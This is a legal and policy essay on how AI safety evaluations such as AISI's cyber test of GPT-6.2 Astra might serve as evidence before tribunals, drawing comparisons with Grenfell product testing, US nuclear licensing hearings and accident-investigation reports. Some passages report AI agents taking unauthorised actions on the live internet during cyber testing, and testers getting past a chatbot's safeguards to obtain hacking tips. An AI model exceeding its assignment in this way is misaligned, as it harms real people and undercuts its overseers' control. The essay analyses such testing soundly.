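AISI wrote the report as a public warning. Suppose a minister had the power to keep models off the British market, blocked GPT-6.2 Astra, and cited the report when OpenAI appealed to a tribunal that hears witnesses.

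The report would prove quite a lot. Nobody had planted a route through the network, and no human helped, so the model must have worked out the attack itself. Its 12 successes in 12 runs are unlikely to be luck. The 95% interval for its true success rate against Zero Energy, calculated as in the earlier examples, runs from about 76% to 100%. But AISI tested the model 12 times on one network, which is much weaker evidence of how many other networks it could breach than tests on 12 different networks would be.

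OpenAI's lawyers would probably begin by pointing out that AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, while the minister's order would apply to a product that has them. To justify the order, the government would also need evidence of how easily an attacker can get past those safeguards. AISI does test this. Earlier in 2026, its testers spent about six hours getting past the safeguards on OpenAI's then-newest chatbot, which gave them hacking tips (The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*). A tribunal would want the equivalent result for GPT-6.2 Astra.

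The lawyers would then turn to the network's defences. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but nobody watching for intruders. Its software updates dated from before September, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. AISI had also switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects some password hashes in a computer's memory, because it worked badly in the simulation. The models were trying to obtain a password hash. A good witness would answer that Credential Guard doesn't protect the copies stored on a domain controller, the server that manages a network's accounts. Whether switching it off mattered would depend on the route the model took in each run, so the tribunal would need the full logs.

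The lawyers could also quote Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, who wrote that the results shouldn't be read as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But Haigh also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The two points are compatible, and a witness with a duty to the court would have to give both.

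AISI described its results as a minimum because the models' behaviour suggested that they could do more (Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). Larger budgets or human help might well produce better results. But the results are a minimum only for attacks under the test conditions. The same model might do worse against a company with a competent security team, so a witness who called the results a minimum without that qualification would be overstating the evidence.

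### The error AISI disclosed

Because a router in Zero Energy had the wrong settings, the models could make their connections appear to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected servers without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, though they still had no passwords. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as calling this a position of "assumed compromise".

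Because of the error, the test shows what a model can do after someone has got it through the outer defences, but little about whether it could have got through them itself. That still matters, since attackers often get inside by tricking an employee. But if the minister had claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a company from the internet, the report wouldn't prove it.

A cross-examiner would also ask what else AISI had missed. Its own review didn't catch the router error, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, and it didn't publish results from a corrected network. At the median price, another 12 runs would cost about $2,000 in model usage, though staff would also have to repair and recheck the network. Publishing before a rerun was reasonable for a warning, because GPT-6.2 Astra was already on the market. A tribunal deciding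 whether to ban the model would have good reason to ask for the extra runs.

Still, the disclosure probably helps AISI more than it hurts. Although the error weakens its most newsworthy claim, AISI published the details before any opponent had a reason to look for them, so OpenAI's lawyers would have learned of the flaw from AISI itself. A tribunal might reasonably conclude that AISI would have disclosed any other problems it knew about, though there may be some it hasn't found.

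AISI's disclosure of a worse failure in the summer supports this. In 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test, AI agents took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations (Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*). AISI published some of the instructions it had given the agents, which let outsiders check its account. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, agreed that the models had gone beyond their assignment but noted that they "didn't actually break any explicit prohibitions" (*Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). A court would need the instructions to make the same check.

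OpenAI's lawyers might also suggest that AISI benefits from alarming results because its budget grows with public concern. That argument would be weak here, because AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, and OpenAI itself had already put both models in its "Critical" category for cyber risk. The report therefore doesn't show how AISI would handle a serious disagreement with a developer whose next model it wants to test.

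### The Grenfell laboratory

Britain has already had to decide whether a safety regulator should do its own testing. In June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, killed 72 people after combustible cladding and insulation spread the flames up the outside of the building. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, examined the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a laboratory that tested such products and that the government had privatised in 1997.

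Celotex, a BRE customer, made most of the insulation on the tower. Its product failed a large fire test in early 2014 and passed a second one in May, on a test wall with extra fire-resisting boards at critical points. The inquiry found that BRE had been complicit, and that its test report did not mention the boards. It also found that BRE staff had advised manufacturers on how to meet the test criteria, and that BRE had wanted to accommodate existing customers at the expense of rigour.

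The inquiry recommended a single construction regulator, partly because responsibility for building safety was scattered across several bodies. It wanted the regulator to test and certify products too. It reasoned that commercial certifiers find it harder to fail a product because they need to win and keep manufacturers' business. A public regulator wouldn't depend on that business.

In February 2025 the government agreed to create the regulator but refused to let it test or certify products, because that would create a new conflict of interest. If a certified product turned out to be dangerous, the regulator would have to investigate its own decision to certify it. The government preferred to leave testing with separate bodies and supervise them more strictly.

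Both sides were responding to a real conflict of interest. The government's plan still lets manufacturers pay the laboratories that judge them, so it depends heavily on good supervision. The inquiry's plan would remove that financial pressure, but public ownership wouldn't guarantee rigour. The inquiry traced BRE's poor work on external walls back to 1991, six years before privatisation. In 2001, BRE tested panels for the government that had the same kind of plastic core as Grenfell's cladding. The panels burned violently, and the results stayed confidential.

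AISI fits the government's preference for keeping testers separate from the regulator, but Britain has no AI regulator to act on its results. It charges developers no fees but needs access to their models, so it still depends on the companies it tests, though less than BRE did. Its testers also help developers strengthen their safeguards. Unlike the Celotex boards, stronger safeguards can make the product itself safer, but the people who helped design them shouldn't be the only ones to judge whether they work.

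A legal right to test models would make AISI less dependent on developers' goodwill without letting it ban models. The inquiry also wanted certificates to include the supporting test results, and manufacturers to give the regulator a product's full testing history. Under a similar rule for AI, a judge could check an AISI finding cited in a developer's safety document against the other tests of the same model.

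## US nuclear licensing, where safety reviewers appear as a party

AISI would probably appear before a tribunal only as a witness, because it makes no decisions. American nuclear safety reviewers are more exposed. Staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, examine a company's application and write up their conclusions, and can then join the hearing as a party to defend them. They have done this for about half a century, but since 2025 the White House and the Commission have changed many of the conditions under which they do it.

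### From application to decision

A company that wants to build a reactor submits an application thousands of pages long. Staff check it against the safety rules and send back questions, sometimes hundreds. The company answers and may change the design. When the staff are satisfied, they publish a safety evaluation explaining why they think the plant meets the rules.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 lets people whose interests a licence may affect ask for a hearing. An opponent, usually a local group or a state government, must file at least one contention, which is a specific objection supported by facts or expert opinion. For example, a general claim that the reactor is dangerous would fail, but a claim that the flood analysis ignores a survey showing that the river can rise two metres higher might succeed.

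A licensing board of three judges, normally a lawyer and two technical experts, decides which contentions to hear, takes evidence on them and rules. The judges belong to what Morgan Lewis' *NRC Announces Presiding Officer Framework For New Reactor Construction Permit ‘Mandatory' Hearings* calls the NRC's independent trial-level body. The loser can appeal to the commissioners, up to five presidential appointees, and then to a federal appeals court.

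### When staff become a party

In the usual kind of hearing, staff must take part if they have refused an application or proposed a penalty, according to eCFR's *Authority and role of NRC staff* (rules as of July 2026). Otherwise nobody would be there to defend the decision. For example, staff rejected an application from the reactor start-up Oklo in January 2022 because it lacked information, and they would have been Oklo's opponent if it had demanded a hearing. The judges can also order staff to join on a particular issue, but must explain why it would help.

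In other cases the staff choose whether to join as a party. Under the July rules, they had 15 days after the judges admitted the contentions to announce their choice and say which contentions it covered. If they join, they have all the rights of a party on those contentions, so they can file motions, call witnesses and appeal.

Staff have nearly always joined reactor cases. They also take positions before the hearing, while the judges are deciding which contentions to admit, and they have often argued that an opponent's objection doesn't deserve a hearing. Arguing over which objections to hear has little to do with explaining a technical finding, and an AI testing body could easily leave it to someone else.

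The NRC has tried less adversarial roles for its staff. When a company transferred a reactor licence to a new owner, staff didn't have to become a party, but they had to put their safety evaluation into evidence and supply a witness to support it (Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Authority and role of NRC staff*). In the NRC's "legislative" hearings, staff can help the judges without having to "assume the role of an advocate" (FindLaw's *Role of the NRC staff*). An AI testing body could copy either model. But the NRC has just abolished its separate procedure for transfers, so staff in those cases will now choose whether to become a party, as they do elsewhere.

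### Keeping advocates away from the judges

NRC employees who investigate or argue a disputed issue may advise the people deciding it only by appearing as witnesses or lawyers, writing to them with copies to every party, or speaking to them after giving the other parties notice and a chance to respond (LegalFix's *Separation of functions*). To get advice from anyone outside their usual advisers, the commissioners must formally appoint that person and tell the parties in writing, according to eCFR. Another rule bars outsiders, including the applicant, from privately discussing the merits with the judges or commissioners.

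This is more than Congress requires. The Administrative Procedure Act (5 U.S.C. § 554(d)) also separates advocates from decision-makers in formal hearings, but it exempts decisions on initial licences because lawmakers thought granting a first licence was closer to making policy than to accusing someone of wrongdoing. The NRC's rule has no such exemption, but the Commission could add one without asking Congress, so part of the protection for an applicant seeking a new reactor licence depends on the Commission choosing not to.

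The Constitution does little to stop an agency from judging a case it has investigated. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a Wisconsin medical board had investigated Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions, and planned to hold its own hearing on whether to suspend his licence. Larkin argued that the board's investigation made it unable to judge him fairly. The Supreme Court unanimously held that combining investigation and judgment does not by itself breach due process. It presumed that officials are honest and noted that judges who issue arrest warrants may later preside at the trial. A challenger therefore has to show something more, such as a financial stake, personal hostility, or other facts that make the risk of bias intolerably high.

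The Supreme Court allowed the same people to investigate and rule in Larkin's case, whereas the NRC gives these jobs to different people. An American AI regulator could therefore probably test a model and rule on it within one agency, as the EU's AI Office does, without violating the Constitution. Developers who want stricter separation would have to rely on statutes and agency rules.

The commissioners are the weak point in the NRC's arrangement. They decide appeals and also run the agency, and the separation rule lets them discuss priorities, schedules and budgets with staff while a case is pending. They may not use those conversations to settle a disputed issue, but a reviewer will still know that the people who may hear the appeal also want the review finished by a certain date.

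### Seeing and questioning the staff's work

Until this year, staff had to assemble a hearing file with the application, their correspondence with the company and their own reports. They also had to disclose other relevant documents, but opponents could not normally see drafts or internal discussions. The parties can't demand anything beyond the required disclosures, so they can't take depositions, as lawyers do in American civil cases.

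Cross-examination is also limited. In most hearings, the judges question the witnesses themselves. The parties may suggest questions, but they need permission to cross-examine. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposed rule *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (March 2026), a federal appeals court accepted in 2004 that this procedure meets the Administrative Procedure Act's requirements for formal hearings. The judges' technical training makes up for some of this, since an engineer on the bench may ask a better question about a stress calculation than a lawyer would. But judges don't represent a client, so they may press witnesses less persistently.

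Each party picks its own witnesses, so NRC managers can choose engineers who agree with the safety evaluation. An engineer who disagrees may never testify. The NRC has had internal procedures that let dissenting staff refuse to sign off on a document and attach their reasons, or file a "differing professional opinion", which a panel of colleagues reviewed before a senior manager decided.

In 2013, Michael Peck, a former chief on-site inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the second procedure to argue that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults nearby. The NRC rejected his view in 2014 after a panel examined it. The NRC may have been right, but the public learned of the disagreement from a leak to the Associated Press. A testing body that sends witnesses to court could disclose such dissents with its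 report, so that the other side can decide whether they matter.

### Seabrook's concrete

In a dispute over the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, the staff defended their own judgement about a set of tests. Seabrook's concrete is slowly cracking because minerals in its gravel react with the cement to form a gel that swells when it absorbs water. In 2016 the owner, NextEra, asked to amend its licence to use a new method of checking whether the affected structures were still strong enough. The method relied on experiments at the University of Texas, where engineers had made large concrete beams, let the reaction develop in them and then loaded them until they failed.

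C-10, a citizens' group from nearby Massachusetts, argued that the beams were a poor substitute for the plant. Its expert, the engineering professor Victor Saouma, said that concrete made recently in a laboratory could behave differently from concrete that had been reacting in a building for decades. The staff joined the hearing as a party and, like NextEra, defended the experiments.

The staff had granted the amendment in March 2019, six months before the hearing. The rules allow this when staff decide that a change involves no significant hazard. The staff's witnesses were therefore defending a decision the NRC had already put into effect, and a ruling against them would have caused embarrassment as well as correcting the decision.

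In August 2020 the judges upheld the amendment and largely accepted the experiments, but they added four conditions that the staff hadn't considered necessary. NextEra had to read certain monitoring instruments every six months, although its plan had allowed gaps of up to ten years. It had to examine every extracted concrete core for internal cracks under a microscope. It also had to carry out an engineering evaluation if the swelling passed a set rate, and monitor the steel reinforcement if calculations suggested that the bars might give way.

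The judges thought the staff were mostly right about the experiments but too relaxed about how the company should check for surprises. OpenAI's lawyers could similarly question how well AISI's simulated network represents a real one. At Seabrook, C-10 could bring its own expert and put this kind of question to a tribunal, whose reasoned answer changed what the company had to do.

The commissioners have also corrected their staff. When the owner of Indian Point, on the Hudson River north of New York City, applied to run its two reactors for another 20 years, New York State objected to the environmental review. It argued that the staff had accepted unrealistic assumptions about the time and cost of cleaning up the region after a severe accident. The licensing board sided with the staff on this point in 2013. In 2016, the commissioners overruled the board on appeal and ordered the staff to redo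 the analysis with other assumptions.

### Do staff favour applicants?

Reactor opponents have long complained that in a hearing they face two adversaries, the company and the government's experts. NRC staff do usually support the licence. The agency also recovers most of its budget through fees from the industry it regulates, including hourly charges for reviewing applications, although Congress sets the budget.

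There appears to be no official count of how often staff and applicants agree, or how often boards disagree with the staff. Outright refusals are rare. A board refused an operating licence for the Byron plant in Illinois in January 1984, and the company got permission later that year after more hearings. In 1997 a board refused a licence for a uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana that the staff had supported, partly because the staff hadn't properly investigated whether racial discrimination had influenced the choice of site. The commissioners reversed part of that ruling, and the company then withdrew its application.

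The staff's defenders reply that the rate of agreement is misleading because the staff resolve their concerns with the applicant before the hearing. Suppose 100 companies apply and the staff find serious problems in 40 of the applications. Thirty of those companies fix the problems and ten withdraw. The staff would then support all 90 remaining applicants at their hearings, which is the same 100 percent rate of agreement that a lax staff would have if it supported all 100 applications as submitted.

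This is a good answer to the raw count, but it doesn't show that the staff are strict. To find that out, someone would have to look at what they asked companies to change. An outsider can at least try this with the NRC, because many of its questions to applicants and the companies' answers are public. CAISI's exchanges with developers are mostly secret, and a judge who saw only a favourable final report couldn't tell whether the testers had forced improvements or had not looked very hard.

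Seabrook is also harder for the staff's defenders to explain, because the judges found gaps after the staff had finished their review and resolved their concerns. The law firm Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) argues that many of the problems with contested hearings have little to do with any material safety issue. That may be true of the average contention, but one hearing that finds a missing safeguard could justify several that find nothing.

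### The 2025 order and the new hearing rules

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to rewrite its regulations. The order requires a final decision within 18 months on a new reactor and within a year on keeping an existing one running. It also tells the Commission to weigh nuclear power's benefits to the economy and national security alongside safety. Three weeks later Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a reason, although the statute allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The dismissal bears on appeals because the remaining commissioners know what happened to their colleague.

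The main change to contested hearings, which took effect this week, is that they will begin as soon as practicable after the judges admit a contention. Previously the judges generally waited for the staff to finish their review. The NRC published the rule on 3 November, and it applies to hearings announced from 3 December onwards. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the NRC expects most cases to take about 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest less than six. The NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, expects hearings to finish no later than the staff's technical review, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026).

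The new timing weakens the usual defence of the staff's record, because the staff will often have unresolved concerns when the hearing starts. It could also make them more independent in one respect, since reviewers who haven't yet published a conclusion have less to defend and could use what comes out at the hearing to ask the company harder questions.

Opponents used to be able to search the finished safety evaluation for weaknesses, but now they may have to argue their case before it exists. If the evaluation later reveals a new problem, they can file another contention, but after a set date they must also meet the stricter test for reopening a closed record.

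Under the March proposal, staff could ask to join a hearing before they had reached a final position. The hearing could wait for them, but they would have to give the issue being heard priority so that they could testify as early as possible. Reviewers would then have to form a view on the part of the design that the opponents chose, on the judges' schedule. A CAISI tester in the middle of an evaluation would face the same difficulty if a court wanted an answer the following week.

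The NRC also ended the staff's duty to assemble a hearing file, because the file covered the whole application even when the dispute was about one pump, and because most of the documents are now online. In its March proposal, the NRC also argued for relieving staff of disclosure duties because they are "a neutral party without a stake in the application". Staff have no financial stake, but Seabrook shows that they can have a stake in their own earlier decision. Opponents need the staff's documents to find out whether that has affected the staff's testimony.

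After public comments, the NRC dropped two other ideas that would have made hearings harder for small groups like C-10. One would have stopped groups from appearing without a lawyer. The other would have made the parties argue the substance of a contention before the judges had decided whether to hear it.

Mandatory hearings, another check on the staff, have mostly lost that role. The Atomic Energy Act requires a hearing on every construction permit for a power reactor, even if nobody objects. These hearings used to come at the end, when the commissioners or a board asked whether the staff's review was adequate, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC could hold mandatory hearings sooner* (2026). Since June they have come near the beginning and are meant for public engagement. They can't check the staff's review because it hasn't started yet. TMIA, a campaign group formed around the Three Mile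 Island plant, objects in *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing Effective June 8, 2026* that a staff facilitator now runs the hearings and that they produce no findings. The NRC holds that the Act never called for specific findings, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) explains.

The commissioners' outside scientific advisers will probably do less too. On 17 November the NRC published a rule that limits its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to reviews the law requires and to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The committee would no longer have to review licence renewals such as Indian Point's. The rule takes effect in February unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The committee's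 chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change.

The White House's budget for 2027 would cut nearly 200 NRC jobs, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks" (FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*). The March proposal describes the staff's freedom to stay out of hearings as a way to protect their review schedule. With fewer experienced reviewers and fixed deadlines, the staff will probably stay out more often. The judges could still order them to take part, but otherwise the judges will have to choose between the company's experts and the opponents' without hearing from the engineers reviewing the reactor.

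## Accident investigators whose reports are kept out of damages suits

Reactor reviewers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission often defend their conclusions before a tribunal. By contrast, Congress keeps the reports of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) out of damages suits. The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates plane crashes and serious accidents involving trains, ships, road vehicles and pipelines. English judges, however, may read an air-accident report and rely on it.

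The NTSB gained its independence slowly. A 1926 law made the Commerce Department responsible for investigating air accidents. Congress created the NTSB in 1967 but attached it to the Department of Transportation, and the NTSB investigated the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which was part of the same department. Congress separated the NTSB from the department in 1975. CAISI is still inside a department whose decisions its findings might contradict, as the NTSB was before 1975.

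### The American ban

Under 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), no part of a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report may be admitted as evidence or used in a civil action for damages over a matter the report mentions. The ban applies no matter how trustworthy the report is. The Navy's crash report in *Beech Aircraft* was admissible as a public record, but the judge would have had to exclude it if the NTSB had written it.

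The ban often helps the companies whose products or staff the NTSB has investigated. After a United Airlines jet crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989, the plaintiffs planned to offer the NTSB's report as evidence for their claims, including one for punitive damages. United and General Electric, which made the engines, asked the judge to exclude any reference to the report, according to *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (1991), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois.

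The NTSB's regulations also restrict testimony, because lawyers could otherwise get around the ban by asking investigators for their opinions in court. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Testimony of Board Employees* (2014), staff may describe what they learned first-hand in an investigation, if the information isn't reasonably available elsewhere and the agency's general counsel approves. They may not give expert opinions or discuss a colleague's report. In damages suits they testify only by answering written questions or giving a deposition, which is sworn testimony taken out of court, normally at their own office.

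Unlike CAISI's staff, who can at least give expert opinions for the government, the NTSB's staff can't give them for anyone. Litigants "must obtain their expert witnesses from other sources", so neither side can present the NTSB's investigators as its own experts.

The regulations justify the ban mainly as a way to protect the NTSB's impartiality. They quote a 1974 congressional report on keeping the NTSB "free of the entanglement of such suits", and add that the agency should not unduly influence the suits. Jurors might treat an official finding of probable cause as the answer. Terry O'Reilly, a lawyer for crash victims' families, told a reporter for Salon's *Crash course in ethics* (1999), "If you get the cop you get the verdict", accepting this point even though the ban can hurt his clients.

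Another common argument for the ban is that witnesses and companies are more candid with investigators whose report can't be used against them. The regulations don't list candour among their purposes, but it became the main argument in England, where a court examined it closely.

### Facts in, conclusions out

The NTSB produces two kinds of report. Its investigators write factual reports on matters such as the wreckage, the weather and the flight recorders. The Board, whose members the president appoints, then adopts an accident report that states the probable cause. eCFR's *Definitions*, current to July 2026, applies the statutory ban on use in damages suits only to the Board's accident report. The NTSB doesn't object if a court admits a factual report.

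In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Technology*, a federal court in Washington State struck out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it. The side that wanted to use them argued that factual information from an NTSB investigation is admissible, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*. That is generally true, but experts should take the facts from the investigators' separate factual reports.

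A claimant can therefore use the NTSB's measurements and pay an expert to interpret them. The expert may reach the NTSB's conclusion but can't tell the jury that the NTSB reached it too. This preserves much of the investigation's value for people who can afford an expert, but less of it for a family that can't.

### Manufacturers inside the investigation

The NTSB has about 400 employees and investigates some 2,000 aviation accidents a year, plus about 500 of other kinds, so it borrows experts from the companies involved. The NTSB's *The Party System* calls these organisations "parties", meaning invited participants rather than opponents in a lawsuit. The FAA joins by right, and the NTSB chooses the others, such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union. It doesn't allow lawyers or anyone else in a litigation role to take part.

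Company engineers work in groups, each under an NTSB investigator. They help gather evidence and check the group's factual report for errors, and the NTSB then publishes the report. The companies take no part in the analysis, but they may submit their own proposed explanation of the accident, which the NTSB also publishes.

These companies can lose hundreds of millions of dollars if an investigation goes badly for them. In July 1996 TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off the coast of New York, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators wanted to know whether heat from the air-conditioning units had created flammable vapour in the fuel tank above them. Boeing, a party to the investigation, said it had no studies on the question, but it had done one for the military version of the aircraft. Salon reported that getting the study released took three years and involved the chairman of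 a Senate subcommittee, Congress's audit office and a freedom-of-information request. Boeing blamed a miscommunication between its civilian and military divisions.

The ban on using NTSB reports was in force throughout, but it was not enough to make Boeing candid. The company still had good reason to worry about the study, because a victim's lawyer could have demanded it from Boeing and used it in court, whatever the NTSB wrote.

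Boeing behaved better in another investigation, when it told the NTSB that its own tests had shown a flaw could jam the rudder of its 737. This led to a redesign costing well over $100 million. Jim Hall, then the NTSB's chairman, cited the case as proof that the system worked. Norman Mineta, a former congressman who had overseen the agency, argued that the participants keep each other honest because each wants to blame someone else.

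Participants don't check one another when they have the same reason to keep quiet. During the inquiry into a 737 crash that killed 25 people in Colorado in 1991, Boeing and United found another 737 with rudder trouble and didn't tell the NTSB until they had had a chance to test it. Victims' families would have had a reason to object, but neither they nor their representatives can be parties to an NTSB investigation. Cynthia Lebow, who directed a RAND study of the NTSB, opposed letting them in because she feared lawyers would rush to sign up clients.

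*Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), the RAND study Hall had commissioned after the Boeing episode, concluded that the party system works well in most circumstances, but that its inherent conflicts of interest may damage an investigation's integrity, or appear to. Lebow wanted the NTSB to keep the system and get more help from bodies such as NASA, the Air Force and universities. As of 2014 the NTSB had not adopted RAND's recommendations on this. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* noted further concerns in 2007 about companies lobbying officials over the wording of findings.

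Keeping accident reports out of damages suits makes conflicts of interest in the investigation easier to tolerate. After a fire destroyed a FedEx cargo plane in 1996, two companies connected with a laboratory machine on board complained that FedEx could take part in the investigation and they couldn't. In *Chiron v. NTSB* (1999), the D.C. Circuit ruled against them, partly because nobody could use the NTSB's report in the companies' lawsuit with FedEx. If CAISI let a developer help with its tests and courts could admit the results, the developer's opponents would have a much stronger complaint.

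In June Anthropic promised that its staff would work beside government evaluators. The NTSB's procedure suggests a sensible limit on their role. A developer's engineers could check that the testers used the right version of the model with the right settings, then leave before anyone interpreted the results.

### *Rogers v Hoyle*

On 15 May 2011, a Tiger Moth biplane crashed in Dorset, killing the passenger, Orlando Rogers, and badly injuring the pilot, Scott Hoyle. Rogers's mother and sister sued Hoyle, claiming he had tried to fly a loop too low and without enough training. Hoyle denied attempting a loop and said the rudder pedals had jammed.

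The Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), part of the Department for Transport, had published a report that was bad for Hoyle. Its inspectors cited witnesses on the ground who saw the plane begin a loop. They also recorded that Hoyle left out several crucial steps when asked how to recover a Tiger Moth from a spin. His lawyers asked the High Court to exclude the report.

The first argument for excluding the report was based on *Hollington v Hewthorn* (1943), which prevents one court's findings from being used as evidence in a later civil case. In *Rogers & Anor v Hoyle* (2013), Mr Justice Leggatt of the England and Wales High Court held that the rule didn't apply, because a judge has to decide on the evidence that the parties bring, whereas inspectors from the Air Accidents Investigation Branch use their own observations and technical knowledge. Their conclusions are expert opinion,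 which a later court may consider.

Hoyle's lawyers also objected that the report broke the court's rules for expert evidence, since it didn't identify its authors or include the signed statement required from experts. In March 2014 the Court of Appeal agreed with Leggatt that those rules cover only experts instructed for the case. Sheehan, who represented the Transport Secretary in the appeal, writes in *Court of Appeal clarifies law on expert evidence* (2014) that if a report includes opinions that need no expertise, the trial judge should read all of it and ignore those parts.

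If a claimant relied on this ruling to bring in an AISI report, the testers who wrote it would not have signed the expert's statement acknowledging a duty to the court, and the judge might not know who they were. Leggatt treated anonymity as a possible reason to give a report less weight, but AISI could avoid that by naming its testers.

The Department for Transport, which includes the AAIB, joined the appeal to argue against admitting its own investigators' report. So did the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body. Both feared that people would tell investigators less if courts could use the results, according to *Landmark English Court of Appeal decision upholds admissibility of accident investigation reports* (2014) by HFW, the law firm that represented the association.

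Leggatt had already rejected a version of this argument. He understood that people might be reluctant to help investigators if doing so could make them witnesses or defendants. But the AAIB's reports don't name those involved, and its underlying records, including witness statements and cockpit recordings, stay confidential unless a court decides that the interests of justice outweigh the harm to investigations. He thought excluding the published report could make matters worse, because lawyers would have more reason to find the witnesses and demand those records.

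The Court of Appeal added that litigants had long used AAIB reports to prepare their cases, with no apparent harm to the AAIB's work. It also considered people who can't afford to investigate a crash themselves. Bevan (2014), in *Rogers and another v Hoyle [2014] EWCA Civ 257*, quotes Lord Justice Christopher Clarke's statement that most claims from civil aviation accidents settle on the basis of the AAIB's reports.

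The court had good grounds for its view of the published report. Its evidence about past cooperation is a little weaker. HFW described the admissibility of these reports before 2014 as a grey area, so some witnesses may have assumed that courts wouldn't use them. The AAIB can also summon witnesses and make them answer, though it rarely has to, according to the Court of Appeal's *Scott Hoyle v Julia Mary Rogers and Another* (2014). People may cooperate partly because they know it could compel them.

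There appears to be no published evidence that witnesses have become less candid since 2014, but such evidence would be hard to collect because investigators seldom find out what a witness chose not to mention. English courts still protect the statements themselves. After a jet crashed during the Shoreham air show in 2015, killing 11 people, the High Court let the police have cockpit film but not the pilot's statements to the AAIB, because disclosure could discourage others from speaking openly.

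Parliament has sometimes restricted the use of investigators' reports more than judges have. HFW noted that the rules for marine accidents already limited their use in court. In 2022 Parliament also made the reports of a new patient-safety investigation body generally inadmissible in civil and criminal cases. Nobody seems to have studied whether sailors or nurses speak more freely than pilots as a result.

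English law protects what people tell the Air Accidents Investigation Branch but lets courts use its conclusions. In the United States, courts can use the facts gathered by National Transportation Safety Board investigators but not the Board's conclusions. The English approach is better at encouraging candour, since witnesses have more to fear from their own words than from an investigator's summary. The American approach does more to keep investigators out of disputes over who should pay.

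### Collapsed buildings and AI models

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is covered by a similar ban in 15 U.S.C. 281a, which keeps its reports on collapsed buildings out of damages suits. After the World Trade Center collapsed, Congress passed the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, which lets NIST send teams to major building disasters and subpoena evidence. The teams look for technical causes and recommend better building codes, and the same ban covers their reports. The Act also restricts the release of some safety information that people volunteer, if releasing it would discourage others from volunteering more.

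The ban doesn't necessarily stop victims from getting compensation. The partial collapse of the Champlain Towers South building in Surfside, Florida, killed 98 people in June 2021. A judge approved a settlement of about $1 billion a year later, while NIST's investigation was still years from finishing. The victims' lawyers had the building's records and could hire their own engineers.

Section 281a covers only structural failures and the work of the construction safety teams, and no similar ban covers AI evaluations. The hospital in the earlier example could therefore ask a judge to admit a CAISI report on the model that helped the intruder, if it obtained one.

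Current law can treat similar findings about AI very differently. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, and the NTSB found that the software hadn't correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Nobody could use the NTSB's accident report in a damages suit over her death. If CAISI tested the same software and found the same flaw, no statute would keep its report out of such a suit.

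### Would a ban suit AI testing?

Excluding an AI evaluation would usually hurt a claimant's case more than excluding a crash report. A crash leaves wreckage, recordings and witnesses, and the NTSB publishes its investigators' factual reports. CAISI's results are mostly unpublished, and outsiders may never see the model version CAISI tested. By the time someone is hurt, the developer may have changed or withdrawn the model. The claimant's expert could test any version still on sale, and a judge might order access to an older one, but that would be slow and expensive.

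A ban on using reports in damages suits could also achieve more for AI testers than it does for the NTSB. The NTSB and the AAIB can legally demand evidence from a company even if it fears a lawsuit, but CAISI and AISI can't. The argument that a ban encourages candour is therefore stronger for CAISI and AISI than for the AAIB, where the Court of Appeal found it unpersuasive.

But a ban modelled on the NTSB's would protect developers only from damages suits over injuries. It would not reassure developers who fear that a testing body's findings will be used to defend government action against them. In June, for example, Anthropic faced an export order from the Commerce Department, which could have cited CAISI's findings to defend the order.

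The worry about undue influence is also weaker for most AI evaluations. An NTSB report often explains the accident the jury is considering. A test that CAISI ran before anyone was hurt would show what the model could do, but the hospital would still have to prove that the intruder used the model and that it made a difference. The test could matter most as evidence that the developer knew about the danger. A ban as broad as the NTSB's could prevent the hospital from using the report even for that, which would protect a developer that had ignored a warning.

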